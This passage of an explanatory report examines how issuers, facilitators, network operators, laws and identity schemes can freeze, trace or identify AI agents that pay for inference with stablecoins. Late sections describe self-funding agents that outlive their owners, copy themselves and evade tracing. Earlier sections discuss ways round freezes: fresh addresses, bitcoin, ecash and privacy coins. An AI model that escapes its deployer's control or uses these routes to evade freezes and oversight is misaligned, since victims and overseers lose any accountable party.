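Getting the money back is slower. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture case on November 23. According to Marquez, the case covers 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, and Circle can't move the tokens out of them. Circle has agreed to issue replacements to the government if the court orders forfeiture. In Wisconsin, prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against Circle after it said it couldn't cancel a victim's stolen tokens and issue new ones. But the Justice Department received the dollar equivalent of frozen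 USDC in an earlier federal case, in October 2023, so a technical limit in the token contract doesn't have to prevent repayment.

The freeze alone is enough to stop an agent that buys inference. But these cases all began with a large theft, a scam or a lawsuit. An agent that spends 79 cents a day on a cheap model is unlikely to face a court order unless it or its funder has done something else to prompt one.

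### The facilitator can refuse first

A facilitator can stop a payment without a blockchain transaction by declining the authorization, and the paying program finds out within the same web request. Coinbase's facilitator rejects "high-risk" addresses as well as sanctioned ones, so it can refuse a payer that no government has sanctioned.

Three facilitators handled 71% of x402 volume in May 2026, according to Ling and colleagues: Coinbase's (32.7%), Dexter (24.7%) and PayAI (13.5%). If real purchases are distributed like total volume, a wallet that all three refused would be cut off from most sellers. The distribution may differ, though, because most x402 payments on Base went in circles or stayed within linked groups of wallets.

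If a facilitator refuses a payment, the money stays in the buyer's wallet. The seller can use a smaller facilitator or its own software instead, but it loses the convenience it hired a facilitator for, and an American seller must still obey sanctions law.

The facilitator's other legal duties are less clear, because it relays signed messages and never holds the money. On July 1, 2026, California began requiring licenses for companies that exchange, transfer, store or issue digital assets for its residents, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). A facilitator might count as transferring assets when it submits an authorization, or it might only be delivering a message to the token contract, which makes the transfer.

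### The network's operator can hold back a transfer

Any one party would find it hard to keep a valid transfer off Bitcoin's ledger, but Coinbase could leave a transaction out of Base because it runs the sequencer, the system that orders new transactions. Ling and colleagues found that Base carried 54% of x402 payments, Solana 35% and Polygon 10%.

If the sequencer ignores a user's transaction, the user can submit it through Ethereum's main network, but this takes longer and costs more. For a small x402 payment, the delay may be as bad as a refusal. The authorization in the specification's example expires after 65 seconds, so an operator that held it for two minutes would stop the payment.

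Some operators can also move funds themselves. After the Binance theft, part of the money was on Arbitrum, whose 12-member Security Council has emergency powers. Nine members approved a temporary change to the software that relays transactions into the network, then used it to send two transactions from the hackers' address without the private key. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that this moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) puts the total at $30 million.

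The council acted within six days of the theft, and it had used the same power in April. Such powers are an important exception to the rule that whoever has the key controls the money, and they may be common. Basis Desk cites the tracking site L2BEAT, which found that 79 of 83 networks of Arbitrum's type give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect. But a council that took money over a disputed one-cent purchase would scare away far more valuable users, so emergency powers are a realistic threat to thieves but not to ordinary buyers of inference.

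### The seller has to pay its own bills

Inference sellers pay for electricity, hardware or access to other companies' models, and most of their suppliers want ordinary money. A seller can convert its USDC at an exchange or use a processor such as Stripe. Either one knows the seller's name, must follow sanctions and identity rules, and can close the account.

This can't stop the developer's payment, which has already settled, but it gives the seller a reason to refuse buyers who could cause it to lose that account. A payment company can also disrupt sales unintentionally. When Coinbase withdrew a product, for example, software could no longer add credit on OpenRouter.

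Ling and colleagues cite one count of 1,853 servers that accepted x402 in mid-May 2026, while tens of thousands of wallets pay through it on Base alone. A seller has to give its receiving address to every buyer who asks for a price, so anyone can find that address. If Circle blocked it, every buyer's USDC payments to it would fail.

| Party | Main legal duties | How soon it can act | What it can't stop |
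|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange or on-ramp | Identity checks, sanctions, reports of suspicious activity | Before the sale, or at once if the money is still in the account | Spending after the customer withdraws |
| Wallet company | Sanctions; identity checks if it holds customers' money | Before the wallet signs | Payments from keys that the program or developer holds directly |
| Facilitator | Sanctions; others unclear | During the web request | Payments that someone else submits |
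| Circle | Sanctions, court orders, stablecoin law | Within minutes of its decision, but it may wait for a court | Payments in other currencies; use of credit already with a seller |
| Network operator | Sanctions | At once to delay a transfer; days for Arbitrum's council to move money | Payments on other networks |
| Seller's exchange or processor | Identity checks, sanctions, reports of suspicious activity | When the seller next cashes out | A payment that has already settled |

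### What the law requires

US sanctions apply to every American party in the chain, including the exchange that sold the USDC and the inference seller that accepts it. A US company may not do business with a sanctioned person, however small the payment, and the government can fine a company that didn't know who its customer was.

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens and to comply with lawful orders to do so. An issuer in the United States can't avoid such orders by designing a token without a block list. The Act also brings issuers under the main US anti-money-laundering law, which requires them to identify customers who buy or redeem tokens with them directly. But most USDC holders get their tokens from someone else and never deal with its issuer, Circle.

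According to Circle, the Treasury was still writing detailed rules on financial crime for stablecoins in April 2026. The Act takes effect no later than January 18, 2027. Circle wants lawmakers to settle what an issuer should do in the first hour after a theft, before any order exists, because a duty to obey orders doesn't cover that period.

Outside the United States, most countries base their rules on the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that places the duties on businesses. Under its guidance, an exchange that sends crypto to a self-held wallet should record who its customer is and who will receive the money, and take extra care where the risk is high. A direct transfer between self-held wallets doesn't involve an exchange, so nobody has to make these checks. The same may be true when an agent pays a seller that manages its own wallet, depending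 on how a country treats the facilitator.

A stricter EU anti-money-laundering regulation begins to apply on July 10, 2027. It will bar crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts, or accounts for coins designed to hide their transactions. They will also have to assess the risks of transfers to and from self-held wallets. The regulation doesn't ban those wallets, and a company doesn't become a crypto service provider just by accepting USDC for inference.

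The law is therefore strictest at the issuer and at the two ends of the developer's payment, where bank money enters and leaves. Between those ends, no business has to ask for the name of a program's owner when the program pays a seller.

### What investigators can trace

The developer's one-cent purchase leaves records in at least four places:

- The exchange has her name, her bank details and the address to which it sent the USDC.
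- The blockchain permanently shows the payer's and seller's addresses, the amount and the time.
- The facilitator has the signed authorization and some details of the purchase.
- The seller has the request itself, including the text for the model, and the internet address from which it came.

An investigator can trace a payment on the blockchain back to an exchange and ask the exchange for the customer's name, usually with a legal order. This works even if the developer never registered with the seller. Tracing gets harder when the money has passed through several wallets, and if someone else gave the agent the money, the trail leads to the donor instead of the developer.

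An x402 payment can carry the web address of the item, a description and a reason for the purchase, according to *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026). The seller and the facilitator both receive these details before any money moves, and the protocol doesn't require either to delete them. The details can be personal, since a web address might contain a customer's name or email address. The text that the program sends to the model normally goes only to the seller.

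Stantchev built a filter that removes personal details before the program sends them. In a test on 2,000 artificial examples, 97% of what the filter flagged was personal information, and its overall score implies that it caught about 83% of the personal information present. The test shows that a filter is practical, but not how often real payments expose personal details, because Stantchev chose how many of the examples contained them.

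Tracing a payment doesn't always identify an address well enough for a court. The US government sought the forfeiture of $7.74 million in crypto that it linked to North Korean workers. According to fnnews, the judge allowed only part of the claim and rejected it for all but one of the disputed addresses, because the government hadn't reasonably identified the others.

Hodge explains that agent payments fall below nearly every alert threshold for payment size but exceed nearly every one for the number of payments. At 79 cents a day, an agent would need about three and a half years to spend $1,000 on inference. If it paid separately for each of its 500 daily calls, it could trigger an alert for unusually frequent payments within hours. A bank might hold a suspicious payment until an employee reviews it, but x402 has no step for human review.

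### New addresses and other kinds of money

All these controls depend on addresses, and a program can create a new address for free. If a facilitator blocks one wallet, the same buyer may return with another, which is a serious weakness in any list-based screening.

A program can switch to a new address after a freeze, but it can't take the frozen money with it. Someone has to fund the new address, and that transfer is public. Researchers have already grouped x402 wallets by tracing such transfers. These links show that wallets probably belong together, but they don't reveal a name unless one of the wallets leads to an exchange or another company that knows its customer's identity.

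A seller that changes facilitators still depends on Circle, because Circle's USDC makes up 99.6% of the value of x402 payments. Nearly every seller in the catalog that TRM examined asks for USDC, and a seller that switched to another token might lose its customers.

Bitcoin is the clearest exception. According to Basis Desk, nobody froze any of the 18,270 bitcoin stolen from Binance, which were worth about $1.4 billion a week after the theft. Nobody froze the stolen ether on Ethereum's main network either. *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that Binance is using Abu Dhabi court orders and notices sent through Bitcoin transactions to reach people who might handle the bitcoin next. An order can't lock the coins, but an exchange that knows about it has good reason to refuse them.

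Lightning payments have the same advantage for an agent, since they use bitcoin. In an ecash system such as Cashu, the mint issues the tokens but can't tell who holds which ones, so it can't freeze a single holder's tokens. It can still refuse all redemptions, and a government could order it to close. Privacy coins hide transaction details on the ledger itself.

NanoGPT and Routstr already sell inference for some of these currencies, so a stablecoin freeze can't cut an agent off from every seller, but it can cut the agent off from most of the market that x402 has created. An agent that pays in bitcoin has fewer sellers to choose from and has to cope with price changes. From July 2027, EU rules will make privacy coins harder to buy and sell through regulated companies. Whichever currency the agent uses, the gateway still needs an account with a closed model's maker to sell access to that model.

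As a result, the controls are good at raising costs but can't reliably stop a determined buyer from getting inference. They also work much better against a wallet that holds $100,000 than against one that holds $5, because the owner can afford to lose $5. An agent using a cheap model needs so little money that it could keep its balance that small for years.

### When a freeze catches lawful users

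On March 23, 2026, Circle froze 16 Ethereum addresses because of a sealed order in a US civil case. None of the owners was under sanctions or had been named as a hacker, and none received a warning, according to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*. One address belonged to a bridge that thousands of people used to move tokens between Ethereum and another network, the Internet Computer. The freeze stopped all USDC withdrawals through the bridge to Ethereum. The Block's *Circle unfreezes one of 16 blacklisted USDC wallets following backlash* (2026) reports that Circle restored one of the other wallets within two days.

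Inference sellers have the same weakness. A gateway may receive every buyer's payments at one address, and an escrow contract may hold deposits from hundreds of agents. If one of those buyers were a criminal, a freeze on the shared address would also block the others. In its policy, Circle acknowledges this risk for platforms that pool customers' money and reserves the right to object to an order on those grounds.

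Faster freezes bring more mistakes. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that some of the wallets the issuers froze that day did not belong to the hackers. Tether also freezes addresses based on its own risk analysis, without waiting for a request, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*. Some Tether customers told Weeks and Kharif that they had to pay a fee to get their money back.

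Court orders don't solve this completely. Circle waited for a court order in the Drift case, and the thieves got away with the money. In the March case it had an order, which shut down a bridge whose users had nothing to do with the dispute. A judge can at least review an order afterwards. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports a similar step in the Binance theft, where an Abu Dhabi court ordered Circle and 17 other companies to keep the stolen tokens frozen and set a further hearing.

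Companies with millions at stake can hire lawyers for a hearing over frozen funds, but a developer whose agent had $50 in a frozen wallet would probably pay more than that for an hour of legal advice.

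## Identifying the party behind a paying agent

Circle can freeze a wallet without knowing whose it is. But anyone seeking compensation for harm that a wallet's owner caused needs a name, and finding the right one means answering three separate questions:

- Which program is paying?
- Which person or company stands behind it?
- Who answers for any harm it does?

Suppose the developer from the earlier example sells her program, along with its private key, to a debt-collection firm. The firm instructs the program to chase unpaid bills, and it sends 10,000 people demands for money they don't owe, in letters written by a language model for a cent each. The inference seller can see which wallet paid, but the wallet's original funds lead back to the developer's exchange account. The blockchain doesn't show that she sold the program, because she did so under a private contract. Even if an investigator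 finds the firm, a court may have to decide whether the firm's instructions or a fault in the developer's code caused the false demands.

x402's designers didn't set out to establish who is responsible for a payment, as Hodge points out. Other developers and companies have since built identity schemes for agents, and these differ in what they prove and in who learns the buyer's name.

### What each scheme proves

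The wallet signature on an x402 payment lets a seller recognize a returning wallet, but it doesn't show whether the wallet belongs to a debt firm or a developer.

ERC-8004 adds a public directory of agents. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and now runs on many similar networks. Each agent gets a numbered token that links to a file describing the agent and its services. An agent can also publish a key there and use it to sign requests, which a service can then check against the directory, according to Base's *Register and sign in your agent*.

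A match shows that the request came from whoever controls the entry, but doesn't identify them. Hodge notes that registration is voluntary and that nobody verifies claims of ownership. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an early draft of the standard, lets an owner transfer the token to someone else. It also states that the registry can't guarantee that an agent works as advertised or is harmless. A related proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8273*, adds that nobody can reliably guarantee that the same agent stays behind an entry. If the developer had registered her program, she could have transferred the entry to the debt firm, and the ledger would show a new address but no name.

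Google's shopping protocol, AP2, instead relies on the user's signed approval, called a mandate, which it says the user can't later deny. In the online checkout described in UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the shop signs the price and the list of items, and the shopping platform returns proof that the user approved that exact order and payment. A user can also sign a broader mandate that lets the agent approve purchases with its own key. Neither kind of mandate shows who the agent is, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.

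PayPal says that under AP2 the user, the merchant or the card issuer is accountable, not the agent. A mandate would be good evidence that the debt firm had agreed to buy 10,000 letters, but it wouldn't show that the firm had approved their contents.

Visa and Mastercard approach the problem by identifying the agent. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent that Visa has approved signs its web requests, and the merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry. The request also carries data showing whether the shopper already has an account with the merchant. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* says that Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's protocol both let merchants link an agent to a consumer. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says a valid signature shows that an agent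 comes from a trustworthy source, which in practice means that Visa has approved the agent. An agent outside the registry may be honest but have no connection to a card company.

The remaining scheme proves that a person exists without naming them. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that nobody registers twice. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person give an agent proof that a human is behind it. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, Coinbase's Erik Reppel called identity the "who" of agentic commerce at the launch, but AgentKit deliberately withholds the person's name.

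Exa's *What is AgentKit?* shows how a seller can use it. Exa runs a search service for AI agents and accepts x402:

1. A program without an API key asks for a search. Exa replies with a 402 that contains a price and a message to sign.
2. The program signs the message with its wallet's private key.
3. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, World's register, which returns an anonymous ID for the person behind it.
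4. If that person has free requests left for the month, Exa runs the search without charge.

Browserbase makes a similar check before it rents out a browser session. Both sellers look up the wallet. If the developer had registered hers before selling the key, the debt firm could therefore have used her proof while the registration lasted, and its requests would have carried her anonymous ID.

| Scheme | What a valid proof shows | Who could name the buyer |
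|---|---|---|
| Wallet signature | Something could use the private key | An exchange, if the money came from one |
| ERC-8004 entry | The request came from whoever controls the entry | Nobody, unless the owner gives a true name |
| AP2 mandate | A user approved the purchase, or set limits for it | Usually the user's payment company |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa approved sent the request | The card issuer, if the consumer pays by card |
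| World's AgentKit | A verified person has backed the wallet | Not the seller, who sees only an anonymous ID |

### What the ERC-8004 registry contains

Because ERC-8004 keeps its records on public blockchains, outsiders can check how people use it. In June 2026, Xiong and colleagues published a study of all 173,473 registrations and 155,300 pieces of feedback recorded on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch to May 13. They also retrieved the files that the records linked to and compared the records with x402 payments.

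| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Entries with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Entries with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

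Most entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created 48% of them, and 1% of the owners' wallets held 58.5%. Concentrated ownership can be innocent, as when an account linked to Nookplot, a platform for agents, received 6,975 entries on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. But such transfers mean that whoever registered an agent may have no role in running it.

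The descriptions are also repetitive. On BNB Smart Chain, 91% of the agents with a usable description claimed to trade or offer financial services, and most of those descriptions came from two templates.

The registry also lets clients rate agents, but ERC-8004 ratings met none of the four conditions that the researchers argue trustworthy ratings must meet. The ratings must measure the same thing, a few bad ones must not be able to control the result, each must reflect a real transaction, and faking them must cost more than it brings in.

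Reviewers used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which a single extreme value can raise or lower by any amount. One such value could reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9, across 1,552 ratings, to zero. Capping ratings at 100 wouldn't prevent manipulation, because the typical agent needs only one more perfect score to bring its average to 90. On Base, submitting a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent there had received 70 cents through x402.

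At least 98.7% of the feedback on each network came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Some reviewers might have been real customers who didn't attach proof, but only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent a signed USDC transfer, which x402 payments normally require, during the period.

The early draft of the standard required an agent to authorize each reviewer in advance, though it stated that this would only partly prevent spam. The version now in use lets anyone except the agent's owner and its operators leave a rating. An owner can get around that rule by using another wallet.

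Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who had first funded each reviewer's wallet and grouping wallets with a common source. A common source is good evidence of coordination, but some flagged reviewers may be independent, because a platform that pays its users' first gas fees would leave the same pattern. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median BNB Smart Chain agent's by 9.

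The standard's developers expected other companies to build rating systems on top of the public data, and they never presented the raw average as a measure of trust. The study recommends that the registry itself use medians, tie each review to a settled payment and limit the influence of any one funding group. These changes would make fake reviews more expensive, but they would also publish a customer's opinions next to its purchases.

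The registry has kept growing. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks in August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback. Their total for Base is about 10,000 lower than the May figure, so the two teams probably count differently. On either count, an inference seller learns little by checking whether a wallet is in the registry, especially if it is absent.

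### What a seller could require

Qu and colleagues favor controls on an agent's surroundings, because an agent that can move between hosts and countries is hard to regulate directly. They suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing and adding obstacles for buyers with no human involved. An inference seller is well placed to do this because it receives the text of each request as well as the payment, and can refuse before running the model. It could require a credential, a deposit or a spending limit.

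Requiring a government ID would identify the buyer, but the seller would then have a record linking the buyer's name to everything they asked the model. The seller would also lose customers who came because they couldn't open an account elsewhere or didn't want to.

Proof that a human is behind an agent is better for privacy, but few people could provide it. EMARKETER's *Biometric agent verification solution raises trust questions over OpenAI link* reports that nearly 18 million people have verified themselves with World. That is about 0.2% of the world's population. It also reports concern about the collection of biometric data and about Sam Altman's role in both World and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

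Exa avoids this problem by making the proof optional. A verified person gets 100 free requests a month, shared among all of that person's agents, and everyone else can pay in USDC. This encourages people to register without turning away paying customers, but a program with nobody behind it can still buy searches.

Without a reward for doing so, an agent has little reason to identify itself. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier published a letter whose writer claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent. Schneier accepted that a person might have written it. The writer complains that websites blocked the agent even though it always said it was an AI, just as they block bots that hide it. The writer also says that identity checks never stopped the agent in 20 hours, because tests meant to exclude software and blocks on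 its internet address stopped it first. One letter of uncertain origin is weak evidence, but a seller that wants buyers to identify themselves honestly shouldn't punish them for it.

A seller could take a deposit without knowing the buyer's name and keep it if the buyer misused the service. Some sellers already use prepaid credit and escrow to protect themselves against unpaid bills. Losing a $100 deposit would have doubled what the debt firm paid for its letters. But a deposit that size would also tie up about four months of inference spending for an agent on GLM 5.3 Flash, and an agent that used several sellers would need a deposit with each. The seller would judge its own disputes, and a buyer without an account would have little chance of appeal.

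Limits would affect expensive agents most. A cap of $1 a day for unidentified buyers wouldn't affect the GLM agent, which spends 79 cents, but the agent on Claude Fable 5.2 would reach it in well under an hour. A cap per verified person is harder to evade than one per wallet. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* describes a test in which World offered 500 hats for sale to agents with verified backers and limited each person to one hat, however many agents they sent. A seller could also offer unidentified buyers only its weaker models, much as OpenAI reserves some products for verified customers. This would hurt honest buyers who want a strong model and have a good reason to stay anonymous.

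If only one seller introduces any of these measures, it will lose buyers to other sellers, especially if it sells open-weight models that several companies offer. The maker of a closed model has more power because it could require every gateway to identify its buyers.

Developers could also move the check into the token itself. In *ERC-8004*, a forum thread about the standard, one developer describes a draft for regulated tokens in which a verified person gives an agent limited authority to spend, and the token's contract checks that authority before each transfer. If USDC had a similar check, every seller would benefit without asking buyers for anything. But like other limits meant only for agents, the rule would have to cover everyone or rely on agents to identify themselves as agents.

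Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that inference sellers must identify their buyers. Sanctions law prohibits American sellers from serving certain people, but it doesn't require them to collect every customer's name. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. That rule would affect where an agent can run more than where it can buy inference. For now, a gateway's contract with its model supplier may give it a stronger reason to identify buyers than the law does.

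### Who answers for the harm

Courts don't treat software as a legal person, so the victims of the false demands can't sue the program. They would have to consider the people and companies around it:

- The deployer is the debt firm. It chose the task and stood to profit, which makes it the obvious defendant.
- The developer could be liable if her code was defective, or if she sold it knowing that it invented debts.
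- A wallet company, if the firm used one, approved payments without seeing the letters. Apart from duties such as sanctions checks, it has little connection to the harm.
- The inference seller supplied the text, but may have had no way to know that the debts were false.

Liability rules vary by country, and more than one party may be liable. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit against a chatbot's developers over a teenager's suicide. The ruling didn't decide whether the developers were liable.

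Selling to a wallet also leaves the seller less protected. Unlike a registered customer, a program that has only signed a payment may not have accepted any terms, and the seller may not know whom to enforce them against.

Qu and colleagues argue that the usual approach fails when the deployer has vanished, because legal liability deters people only if an identifiable owner remains accountable. A self-funding agent could keep running after its owner lost interest or control. Over time it could change its strategy and start copies of itself, making its actions harder to trace to its author's decisions. Some people would release such an agent as an experiment or out of malice, and the threat of a lawsuit might not deter them.

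One response would be to give agents a limited legal personality, like that of a company. A victim could then sue the agent itself, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could let people shift blame onto their software. They prefer to make the agent's funds open to seizure while also keeping the people who enabled or profited from it liable.

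Existing law covers much of this. People can be liable for dangerous things they set loose, even if they were no longer watching when the damage happened. If someone releases an agent that nobody can stop, a court can ask whether that decision was reasonable at the time. The agent's later changes might make a specific harm harder to foresee, but a deployer who deliberately gave up control would struggle to use the loss of control as a defense. If the deployer has died, victims can usually claim against the estate.

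The authorities can also take an agent's money without the agent being a legal person. In US civil forfeiture, the government brings its claim against the property itself, so it can proceed even if it never finds the owner. US authorities already use forfeiture to recover stolen crypto, as in the Binance case.

That answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A court can't order an unidentified deployer to pay, and an estate may be empty. Forfeiture generally requires a link to a crime, and it achieves little against bitcoin that nobody can freeze or a wallet that holds $5. Legal personality wouldn't help, because someone who sued an agent with $5 could still collect no more than $5. A compulsory bond would help if deployers paid it before launch, but the people most likely to abandon an agent are the least likely to comply.

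If the debt firm had closed and left the program running, its victims would find a nearly empty wallet and a developer who might have done nothing wrong. The host and the inference seller would still be operating. The seller couldn't have told from a one-cent request that a debt was false, but it could stop serving that wallet once a victim had complained. If it kept selling the letters, a court would be more likely to hold it responsible.
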